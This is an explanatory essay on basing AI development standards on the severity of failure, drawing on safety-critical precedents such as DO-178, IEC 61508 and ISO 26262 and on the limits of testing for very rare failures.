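# Setting AI development standards by the severity of failure, and writing requirements that can be tested

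## What a development standard requires and how compliance is checked

A development standard is a published set of requirements for how an organisation designs, builds, tests and maintains a system. Makers of aircraft, industrial control equipment and cars work to such standards. In these industries, the worse the harm a failure could do, the rarer the failure must be and the more strictly the company must develop the system. Standards bodies, legislators and AI companies are now trying to apply the same practice to AI. They disagree about how closely a standard should prescribe developers' practices, and about whether anyone can check compliance with a standard that specifies only the result.

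### Who writes standards, and what makes them binding

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies. Their technical committees write many of the standards that matter for software and AI. Their shared drafting rules (ISO/IEC, 2021) define a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results" for repeated use. An international standard needs the approval of at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. CEN and CENELEC do the corresponding work for Europe. Companies also use documents from government agencies in much the same way, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An ISO/IEC standard usually takes about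 three years from first proposal to publication, according to NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability. People who sent comments to the agency also objected that industry dominates the work.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which ISO/IEC define as an objectively verifiable criterion that allows no deviation if a company wants to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a company may decline and still conform. The drafting rules forbid "must" as a substitute for "shall" and reserve it for constraints from outside the document, such as national law. Under ISO/IEC 23894, the two bodies' guidance on managing AI risk, top management "should consider" how the organisation communicates about AI risks, so a company whose managers never consider it has not breached a requirement. NTIA likewise wrote that guidelines "do not constitute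 compliance regimes".

A standard is not legally binding by itself, even if it uses "shall" throughout. A legislature can make it binding by referring to it in a law, and a buyer can do so by writing it into a contract. *Standardizing Intelligence* (Imperial, Jones and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) lists pharmaceuticals, cars and energy as sectors where certification is a legal or contractual requirement. The European Union uses a softer method, called a harmonised standard. The European Commission requests the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and those who follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

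Negligence law can have a similar effect without any legislation. When an injured party sues, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and US judges often look to customs and standards to decide. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards therefore already carry legal weight. However, in their leading example, a US court held in 1932 that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, even though it was common practice, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that met a weak industry standard could still lose in court.

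### Severity, probability and risk

Severity is how bad the harm from a given failure would be, whatever its probability. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) gives an example scale with three levels: negligible (no injury, or temporary discomfort), moderate (a minor injury that needs medical or surgical treatment) and significant (serious injury, permanent impairment or death). Grading severity takes judgement. The EU's guidelines for its alert system on dangerous products have four categories, which depend partly on whether the victim can recover. A note in the *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, adds that the assessor should change the category where necessary and report the change.

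Risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, probability includes people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm once the event has begun.

A consequence-based standard uses the severity of a possible failure to set the required risk level, the required development practices, or both. Many such standards use assurance levels, which are grades based mainly on severity that determine how strict development and checking must be. For frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time), the nearest equivalent is the risk tier, a band of capability or expected harm with a set of required safeguards. A purely consequence-based scheme sets the level by severity alone, while a risk-based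 scheme also uses exposure and the chance of averting the harm.

The two can give different answers for the same product. Take an invented hospital assistant, a program that reads a patient's record and proposes a dose of medicine. A large overdose can kill, so a severity-only scheme puts the assistant at the top level and asks nothing further. A risk-based scheme asks how the hospital uses it. Suppose the assistant makes 100,000 proposals a year, one in 10,000 is dangerously high, and pharmacists stop 95% of the dangerous ones. The number that reach patients each year is then

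100,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.05 = 0.5,

or one every two years. Without the pharmacists it would be ten a year. On those figures the developer has an argument for a lower level.

That argument depends on estimates that may be wrong. Pharmacists who have seen thousands of good proposals may stop looking closely, and if they catch only half of the dangerous ones, five a year get through. A severity-only scheme does not depend on such estimates, which is an advantage when a technology is new and has no failure record. But it also treats a rarely used, well-guarded tool the same as one that acts alone on every ward.

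### Kinds of requirement

A standard also has to state what the developer must do at a given level. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work it targets.

- A prescriptive requirement names the practice, method, feature or limit a developer must use. It targets the acting stage, and Coglianese and Lazer call it technology-based.
- An outcome-based requirement, also called performance-based, states the result and leaves the means to the developer. It targets outputs.
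- A management-based requirement obliges the developer to plan, document and run its own process for controlling risk. It targets planning.

ISO and IEC drafting rules tell committees to express requirements in terms of performance rather than design "whenever possible", because this leaves the most room for technical development. In their example of a table, a design requirement would call for four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would set stability and strength criteria that the table must meet under test. But ISO and IEC also accept that performance testing can be complicated, costly and slow, and that for some products, such as pressure vessels, someone has to inspect the manufacturing process itself.

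Food safety shows why a regulator might choose the management route. US inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry processors to analyse the hazards at each stage of production, identify the points where they could control them, set a limit for each point and keep records. Firms choose their own limits and methods. Inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples, and a firm that ships contaminated food can be in violation regardless of its plan. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that such rules can work well where firms differ and regulators have difficulty monitoring results. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend the same approach for AI, where they consider fixed regulatory barriers unrealistic. They argue that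 AI is too varied for such barriers, according to the summary in the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025).

Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and principles. A rule settles in advance what counts as compliance, as a speed limit does. A principle, such as a duty to drive with due care, leaves much of that decision to whoever applies it later. Prescriptive requirements are usually rules, and so are outcome requirements with a numerical limit. Management duties often combine the two, since the obligation to have a plan is a rule and the obligation to make it adequate is a principle. The EU's AI Act relies heavily on principles. Pouget and Zuhdi cite its requirements that people be able to "effectively" oversee certain AI systems and that data have "appropriate statistical properties". Such wording can cover technologies that its drafters did not foresee,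 but it also leaves companies unsure how to comply. Pouget and Zuhdi warn that a similar lack of clarity in the EU's data protection law disproportionately harmed small and medium-sized firms.

### Testable requirements

Conformity assessment is the procedure for deciding whether a product or organisation meets a standard or law. It includes testing, inspection, auditing and certification. The developer, a customer or an independent body can carry it out. CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment* requires that a standard be usable by all three, so its text must contain all the information an assessor needs.

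A requirement is testable if two competent assessors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict of pass or fail. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2009), a guide to writing requirements that people can check, comes close to this definition by saying that results should be comparable when different parties assess conformity. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), keeps comparability as one of five principles. The drafting rules apply the same idea to individual phrases, banning "sufficiently strong" as subjective. They also ban any reliability or lifetime requirement that no known test can verify in a reasonably short time, which is a serious obstacle when the failure is very rare.

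An outcome-based requirement passes the two-assessor test when someone can measure the outcome. Pouget and Zuhdi describe a European Commission specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. The specification sets the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, the metrics to record and the thresholds to exceed. The thresholds are essential because, if a standard only explains how to measure a risk, two assessors can agree on the measurement and still have no basis for judging whether the risk is acceptable. NTIA cautions that compliance with such a standard does not show that a company has managed its risks acceptably. A requirement that names a practice can also be untestable, since two assessors could easily disagree about whether a developer had used "modern review techniques".

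### One safety demand written four ways

The hospital assistant can serve again. The demand is that it should not expose patients to dangerous overdoses.

The requirement might be written as a principle: "The assistant shall propose safe doses and shall operate under appropriate human oversight." An assessor would ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One assessor might accept a study of past adult patients, while another might insist on a trial that includes children. A developer could comply on paper by building the argument around the evidence it already has and treating a confirmation button as oversight, even if busy doctors press it without reading the dose.

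Requiring a measurable outcome removes most of that disagreement. For example: "On 10,000 test cases that the assessor holds in secret, the assistant shall propose no more than five doses above the hospital's listed maximum for the patient's age, weight and kidney function." The assessor needs the cases, the log of proposals and proof that the hospital will run the same version of the software, and can then reach a verdict by counting the doses above the maximum. But the developer could pass by tuning the assistant to propose low doses for everyone, so that a patient with a severe infection receives too little antibiotic. The test cases might also include hardly any newborns, or the five permitted errors might all be tenfold overdoses. ISO/IEC warn drafters about this weakness, asking them to take care that performance requirements do not omit important features.

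Written as a management duty, the requirement could read: "The developer shall identify the ways in which the assistant could propose a harmful dose, assign a control to each, record incidents and review the plan every six months." The assessor would read the hazard list, the incident log and the minutes of the reviews, and would interview staff. Two assessors would agree that the documents exist but might well disagree about whether the analysis is any good. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that "good management" is ambiguous. A developer can also hold every review on time and still leave an inconvenient hazard off the list. Kierans and colleagues cite research on a similar problem in Japan's nuclear sector, where critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

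A prescribed practice leaves the assessor the least to interpret. For example, a standard could say: "Before the assistant displays a dose, a separate program shall compare it with the hospital's listed maximum for that patient and shall block any dose above it." The assessor inspects the code, enters some excessive doses and checks whether the program blocks them. But a system can meet this requirement and still fail in ways it doesn't cover. If a nurse enters a 20-kilogram child's weight in pounds, as 44, and the program treats the number as kilograms, it calculates a maximum more than twice the correct one and lets an overdose through. Prescribing a practice can also rule out better safeguards invented later. When a standard has to specify a material or product, ISO/IEC have drafters add that any other "proved to be equally suitable" is acceptable. A similar clause would help here, although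 assessors would then have to judge what counts as equally suitable.

A real standard for the assistant could combine several of these forms, with the blocking program as a minimum, a measured error rate in addition, and a duty to look for hazards that neither covers. How to combine them depends on three questions that recur when people try to set AI standards by the severity of failure. First, should severity determine the failure rate a standard permits, the practices it requires, or both? Second, how specific must a requirement be before independent assessors can agree on a verdict? Third, how should a standard that specific change as the technology does? AI systems can change in months, while ISO and IEC committees must decide by a fixed "stability date" whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw each document.

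## How aviation and industry tied severity to failure rates and development practices, 1967 to 2011

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, proposed that the tolerable frequency of a reactor accident should fall as its consequences grow. Regulators at the time assessed a reactor against a fixed set of "design basis accidents", which its safety systems had to withstand. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, writes that Farmer disliked how arbitrary this approach was and wanted to analyse a spectrum of accidents, each with its own probability and consequences. In the same decade, British aviation regulators worked out a similar rule for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Makers of industrial control systems and cars later developed their own versions, and by 2011 all these industries had assurance levels for software.

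### Farmer's curve and the meaning of its slope

Farmer measured the consequences of an accident by how much iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine, it would release. He drew a limit line on a graph of frequency against size of release, with logarithmic scales on both axes. An accident was acceptable if its estimated frequency lay below the line. The line's slope was about −1.5, so an accident that released 100 times as much iodine-131 had to be about 1,000 times rarer. According to Wellock, Farmer made the limit stricter for large accidents because he believed the public was more averse to one large accident than to many small ones.

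Safety authorities later drew similar limits for deaths. Their graphs, called FN curves, show the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of teaching material from the Dutch technical university, gives the general form of the limit:

frequency of accidents with at least n deaths ≤ C / n^α

C is the highest permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. The exponent α sets the steepness of the line, which has a slope of −α. Dutch authorities use a reference line with C = 1 in 1,000 per year and α = 2 for hazardous sites such as chemical plants. The table compares it with an invented line that starts from the same point but has a slope of −1.

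| Deaths in one accident | Limit with a slope of −1 | Limit with a slope of −2 (Dutch line) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | once in 1,000 years | once in 1,000 years |
| 10 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 1 million years | once in 1 billion years |

A slope of −1 gives frequency and deaths equal weight. A plant that kills one person every 100 years is then as acceptable as one that kills 100 people every 10,000 years, since both average 0.01 deaths a year. A line with a slope of −2 that allowed the first plant would allow an accident with 100 deaths only once in a million years.

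Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) showed that Farmer's line is a probability density, which describes accidents around one particular size, while an FN curve gives the total frequency of all accidents of at least a given size. The same slope therefore implies a different total risk on each graph.

The steepness of the line is partly a value judgement. A society may find it harder to recover from a single disaster than from the same number of deaths spread over many years. However, Bowen, who proposed limits for British industry in 1975, argued against a stricter frequency limit for disasters because companies would struggle to show that they met it. Bowen preferred to keep the ordinary limit and require about 99% confidence that a plant met it. Later British papers, including one that Farmer co-wrote in 1976, gave Farmer's line a slope of −1.

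Many companies use a cruder tool, the risk matrix, which is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. TU Delft notes that a matrix helps people set priorities quickly but generally ignores the cumulative effect of several hazards. Twenty hazards could each be rated tolerable even if their combined risk would be unacceptable.

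A matrix can also rank two hazards in the wrong order. Suppose that one severity band covers accidents with one to ten deaths, and that accidents are "occasional" if they happen more often than once in 100 years and "remote" if they happen less often. A hazard that kills one person every 90 years is then occasional, and one that kills nine people every 110 years is remote, so the matrix rates the first as worse. But the second causes 0.082 deaths a year on average, more than seven times as many as the first. Narrower bands reduce such errors but do not eliminate them.

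Farmer's approach also depends on estimates of frequency, which could be unreliable, as the nuclear industry soon found. Around 1970, US experts were debating how often a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine upset, such as a loss of feedwater. The manufacturer General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between one in 100 and one in 10,000, according to Wellock. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the US Atomic Energy Commission, told his superiors that reactor vendors were using "fake probabilities". Very small figures usually come from multiplying the failure rates of several components, which is valid only if the components fail independently. At a West German reactor, a single manufacturing defect had disabled the shutdown relays together. To deal with this problem, a Canadian working group proposed in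 1978 that designers could not claim a safety system was unavailable less than one time in 1,000, whatever they calculated.

### One in a billion flight hours

Under aviation's best-known safety figure, a catastrophic failure condition may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in or near it, such as the loss of all control over pitch. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), which then coordinated aviation rules in Europe, set out the reasoning behind this limit in four steps in its guidance *System Design and Analysis*.

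1. Past experience showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Problems with aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. New aircraft should do no worse, so all system failures together should cause a serious accident no more than once in ten million hours.
4. Nobody can check that total until engineers have analysed every system on the aircraft. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

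The whole calculation is

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can confirm the figure by flying a test aircraft until it fails.

The last step is the weakest, and the JAA guidance describes the number 100 as assumed "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause a serious accident every million hours, which is the old rate for all causes combined.

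The expected number of catastrophic failures also depends on the size of the fleet. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives an alternative explanation of the 10⁻⁹ figure that assumes 100 aircraft of a type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about ten million hours, so 100 conditions at 10⁻⁹ per hour each would lead to about one expected catastrophic failure in the life of the type. But manufacturers now build some types in the thousands. A fleet of 5,000 on the same schedule would fly about 500 million hours and, with every condition at its limit, would have about 50 expected catastrophic failures.

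Regulators have kept the figure anyway. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued in 2024, states that the numbers help engineers judge individual failure conditions and are not accident-rate goals. The FAA considers the safety achieved in service with them acceptable. Passing the calculation is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

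The guidance sorts failure conditions into five classes. Each step up in severity from minor to catastrophic cuts the permitted probability by a factor of 100.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some physical discomfort for passengers | About 10⁻³ ("probable") |
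| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more crew workload, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ ("remote") |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 10⁻⁷ ("extremely remote") |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ ("extremely improbable") |

The scale has hardly changed since Concorde. British regulators wrote the four harmful categories into Concorde's standard in the 1960s, but at first they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ for all catastrophic conditions combined, with no limit for each one. They divided this limit among 100 conditions when they turned the Concorde rules into general British requirements. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 with three categories, and in 2024 it added "hazardous" as a separate category, in line with European practice.

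There is a further rule that has nothing to do with probability. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Designers therefore need backups, and a backup can itself fail without anyone noticing. In one of the FAA's examples, an unnoticed failure is present one time in 1,000, and the other component fails at a rate of one in a million per hour. Multiplying the two gives

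1/1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

In this way, engineers can support a one-in-a-billion figure with component data they can collect. The method assumes that the components fail independently, the same assumption that caused problems in the nuclear industry, so the guidance calls for separate studies of events that could disable both components, including fires, burst tyres and maintenance errors.

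The FAA exempts certain emergency exit and lighting failures from its probability rule and instead requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations. It does this because evacuations vary so much that it has been unable to define scenarios in which a manufacturer could calculate how often escape equipment would fail when people needed it.

### How severity selects software practices

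Failure rates make sense for parts that wear out. If an airline runs thousands of identical pumps, engineers can count how many fail each year. A software error, however, is present from the day the programmer makes it and causes trouble only when a particular combination of inputs occurs. The JAA guidance says it is not feasible to assess the number or kind of errors that remain after testing, and refers software developers to a separate document. The FAA adds that exhaustive testing can be impossible for complex systems. Its solution is development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity of the possible failure determines how rigorous that work should be.

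The separate document for software is DO-178. RTCA, a US non-profit that develops aviation guidance, published version DO-178B in December 1992 and its successor, DO-178C, in December 2011. Each version assigns software to one of five levels. In the table, an objective is independent if someone other than the item's developer must check that it has been met. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised.

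| Level | Worst failure condition | DO-178B objectives (independent) | DO-178C objectives (independent) | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 (25) | 71 (30) | Statement, decision and modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 65 (14) | 69 (18) | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 57 (2) | 62 (5) | Statement |
| D | Minor | 28 (2) | 26 (2) | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

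AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, an introduction from a company that sells programming tools, gives typical examples of systems at each level. Fly-by-wire controls, which carry the pilot's commands electronically, are at level A, fuel management at B, radio communication with air traffic control at C, the flight data recorder at D and passenger entertainment at E. One aircraft can mix levels if the developer shows that the lower-level software cannot interfere with the rest.

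The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and record-keeping. One is that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. The developer chooses the programming language and the review method, but must produce certain plans and documents and be able to trace each requirement to its code and tests. Rushby therefore distinguishes DO-178B from prescriptive standards. But DO-178B is not fully outcome-based either, because it specifies the intermediate results of development but not how often the finished software may fail.

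Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, and much of the difference between them is in which checks must be independent. At both levels, somebody independent must confirm that the software requirements match the system requirements, that the algorithms are accurate, that the code follows the detailed requirements and that the tests cover the code. Level A adds independent checks of, for example, the software's architecture and the correctness of test procedures and results. At levels C and D, only quality assurance must be independent, including audits of whether the developer followed its own plans.

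Level A also adds a stricter form of structural coverage, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For example, suppose an aircraft should deploy its thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow it down, only if it is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. The programmer writes "or" instead of "and".

- Statement coverage, which level C requires, means that the tests execute every statement. A single test on the ground with the lever pulled is enough. The reversers deploy, as they should, and the error goes unnoticed.
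- Decision coverage, which level B adds, means that each decision comes out both true and false. The tester adds a case in the air with the lever untouched. The reversers stay closed, which is again correct, and the faulty program passes.
- MC/DC requires tests that show each condition changing the outcome on its own. The tester must therefore try the lever in the air, and also the ground without the lever. The faulty program deploys the reversers in flight, and the tester finds the error.

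For a decision with n conditions, MC/DC usually needs about n + 1 tests, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is about 11 tests instead of 1,024.

Rushby points out that this one objective serves several purposes. Testers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so the requirements have to be nearly as detailed as the code. Gaps in coverage also reveal code that corresponds to no requirement. A developer may propose an alternative method that satisfies the "intent" of an objective, but DO-178B mostly doesn't state that intent. An alternative that tested the code thoroughly could still lose the other two benefits without anyone noticing. Machine learning fits these standards badly partly because they rely on detailed requirements.

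### Safety integrity levels in industrial control

The IEC first published IEC 61508 between 1998 and 2000 and revised it in 2010. The standard covers electronic safety systems in general, such as emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has a numerical band, which limits the chance that a system fails when needed if it rarely has to act, or its dangerous failures per hour if it works frequently or continuously.

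| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The level depends on how much the system has to reduce the risk. Suppose the pressure in a chemical vessel rises dangerously once every ten years, and the company will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years. Its shutdown system may then fail at most one time in 2,000, because

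1/10 per year × 1/2,000 = 1/20,000 per year.

That falls in the band for SIL 3. If the company adds an independent relief valve that works nine times out of ten, the shutdown system is allowed to fail ten times as often, or one time in 200, and SIL 2 is enough. The explosion would be just as bad in both cases. Severity influences how often the company can tolerate an explosion, but the required SIL also depends on how often the danger arises and what other protection exists.

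Like aviation, IEC 61508 treats hardware and software differently. Engineers calculate whether random hardware failures stay within the band. For software, they consult tables that list techniques and rate each one at each level, from "not recommended" through "recommended" to "highly recommended". Full MC/DC coverage, for example, is recommended at SIL 1 to 3 and highly recommended at SIL 4. A developer can leave out a highly recommended technique but has to document the reason and agree it with the assessor. The tables are more prescriptive than DO-178B because they name techniques, but more flexible because the developer may argue for a different selection. The required independence of the safety assessor also increases with the level, from an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4.

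### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

Carmakers adapted IEC 61508 in ISO 26262, which ISO published in 2011. It has four automotive safety integrity levels, or ASILs, from A to D, and D is the strictest. Below them is a category called QM, for quality management, where the company's ordinary quality procedures suffice. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three factors:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries where survival is uncertain, or death.
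- Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. It runs from E0, which is practically never, to E4, more than 10% of operating time. E2 means less than 1% and E3 means 1% to 10%.
- Controllability is whether the driver or others could avoid the harm. C1 means that at least 99% of people could, C2 at least 90% and C3 fewer than 90%. At C0 almost anyone could.

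If none of the three ratings is zero, adding them gives the same result as the standard's table. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

For example, a power steering fault that turns the wheels sharply on a motorway could send the car into a barrier or another vehicle at high speed, so the severity is S3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time on motorways, so the exposure is E4. If the steering motor is so strong that most drivers could not hold the wheel, the controllability is C3, and the total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D.

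If the manufacturer fits a weaker motor, and trials show that 95% of drivers can hold the car in its lane, a crash would still be as severe as before, but controllability improves to C2. The total therefore falls to 9 and the level drops to ASIL C. As a result, the target for random hardware failures loosens from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, and MC/DC goes from highly recommended to recommended.

ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 are therefore risk-based schemes. Aviation's scheme is mainly consequence-based, since the class of the failure condition alone sets both the permitted probability and the software level. Farmer's line is also consequence-based, because the size of the release determines the permitted frequency, but Farmer proposed no accompanying development practices. Of these schemes, aviation's comes closest to using severity to set both the failure rate and the development practices.

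Aviation engineers take controllability into account when they assess severity. The JAA guidance tells them to consider "any required or likely crew action" when they classify a failure condition. A fault that would be catastrophic if pilots could not correct it may count as major if they can correct it easily. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. Engineers may assume that the crew will respond correctly if pilots can recognise the problem and the response does not overload them.

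### Disputes over classification

A lower level saves a company a great deal of work. A developer that moves its software from level B to level C under DO-178B drops eight objectives, decision coverage and nearly all the independent checks. Companies therefore have a reason to argue for the milder classification at every boundary, and the factors that determine it are often open to dispute. Two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether 88% of drivers would keep control of a car, which is rated C3, or 92%, which is rated C2.

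Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a new function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false data from a single sensor. During development, Boeing had rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond in time. A catastrophic rating would have triggered the rule that no single failure may cause the outcome. In 2020 the US Congress passed an aircraft certification law that requires manufacturers to clearly document certain failure modes and pilots' response times to them, and the FAA's 2024 guidance implements that requirement.

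Rushby describes how the FAA delegates much of its software oversight to Designated Engineering Representatives, whom the FAA approves but the manufacturers employ. The obvious objection is that this creates a conflict of interest. Defenders reply that these engineers know their own systems better than outsiders could, and that delegation lets the FAA have far more people checking the work.

Companies that use levels can also point out that disputes over classification happen early and in writing. The manufacturer has to write down why it thinks a failure is only major, and a regulator or assessor can challenge that reasoning. If every system had to meet the strictest requirements, there would be no such disputes, but developers would spend as much effort on the entertainment screens as on the flight controls.

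### Whether stricter practices deliver the failure rates

Level A software goes into functions whose catastrophic failure should occur no more than once in a billion hours, but none of its 66 or 71 objectives measures a failure rate. The objectives provide evidence that the software is correct, and higher levels require more of that evidence. Rushby calls this a conundrum and says it has received little attention. More evidence of correctness plausibly makes failure less likely, but nothing in DO-178 shows that level A work yields a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and level B work 10⁻⁷. The technique tables in IEC 61508 have the same gap. The standard offers no measurements showing that software developed with SIL 3 techniques fails a tenth as often as software developed with SIL 2 techniques.

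One proposed explanation is that assurance work makes it more likely that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software cannot fail, so

chance of failure ≤ chance that the software is imperfect × chance that it fails if imperfect.

Industries rely on different factors in this product. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and require extensive random testing to show that the second is below about one in 1,000. Aviation regulators assume that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1. DO-178B would therefore have to reduce the chance that level A software is imperfect to below about one in a billion.

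Rushby doubts that it does. No crash in passenger service had been attributed to software when he wrote, but there had been one accident with serious injuries and several other incidents. The software involved had flown for far less than a billion hours, which suggested a failure rate of around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft intensively, beyond what DO-178B takes into account, and this testing might plausibly bring the second factor down to 10⁻³. The contribution of DO-178B would then be

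10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴,

or a one-in-10,000 chance that level A software is imperfect. This is a rough estimate, and Rushby acknowledges that the formula is simplified and that a full treatment would need to handle rates per hour. But it leaves a gap of a factor of 100,000 between the assurance that the 10⁻⁹ target seems to need and the assurance that the standard may provide.

The best reply is the safety record. Software failures have caused very few deaths compared with the hours airliners have flown, and software has also prevented accidents. Crashes in which crews flew a working aircraft into terrain accounted for about half of all aviation deaths before airlines installed computerised systems that warn pilots of approaching ground. Rushby reports that these systems have largely eliminated such crashes. Standards also collect the experience of many companies, which gives developers a solid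 minimum even if nobody can say how much each objective contributes.

However, DO-178's contribution to the industry's good record cannot be separated from that of everything else the industry does. Investigators examine every accident and incident, and their findings inform later standards. Airliners resemble each other closely, and new generations arrive only every 10 or 20 years. A few experienced companies build the systems, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers. Rushby suggests these conditions may explain part of the record, and warns that outsourcing to less experienced firms was already weakening some of them.

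Accident reports and anecdotal evidence traced essentially all of the failures that did occur to wrong requirements, and none to programming mistakes. AdaCore describes DO-178B as more a correctness standard than a safety standard, because its objectives concern whether software meets its requirements, while separate system-level work decides what those requirements should be. The 737 MAX crashes, several years later, fit this pattern. MCAS did what its requirements specified, but those requirements allowed one faulty sensor to make it push the nose down repeatedly, a flaw that more code coverage would not have caught. Rushby recommends that such standards include an explicit argument for why the evidence they require shows that the system is safe, so that people can examine the argument and find its weak steps.

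## Why rare failures cannot be tested for, and the dispute over prescriptive rules, 1972 to 2013

In 1993 two papers explained why running level A software and counting its failures cannot show, before it enters service, whether it fails less than once in a billion hours. Their reasoning is the best argument for prescribing practices, because an assessor can check a practice long before anyone could observe the failure rate. British safety law, however, had been moving from detailed rules towards stated goals since the 1970s.

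### How long a test would have to last

Suppose that software fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

e^(−λT).

At a rate of one failure per billion hours, the software would pass a test of a million hours 99.9% of the time. But software ten times worse would pass 99% of the time, so a pass says very little about which of the two the tester has. For 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the test must be so long that software exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

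e^(−T/10⁹) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years. If one failure occurs during the test and the developer does not change the software, the required test time rises to about 4.7 billion hours. The table gives the failure-free time for less demanding targets.

| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
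|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, one of the 1993 papers, Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that 10,000 copies running together would take about 114 years to produce one expected failure. The NASA systems they had in mind were so expensive that a tester could rarely afford more than ten copies.

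Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching the software run for t₀ hours without failure. On their assumptions, the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

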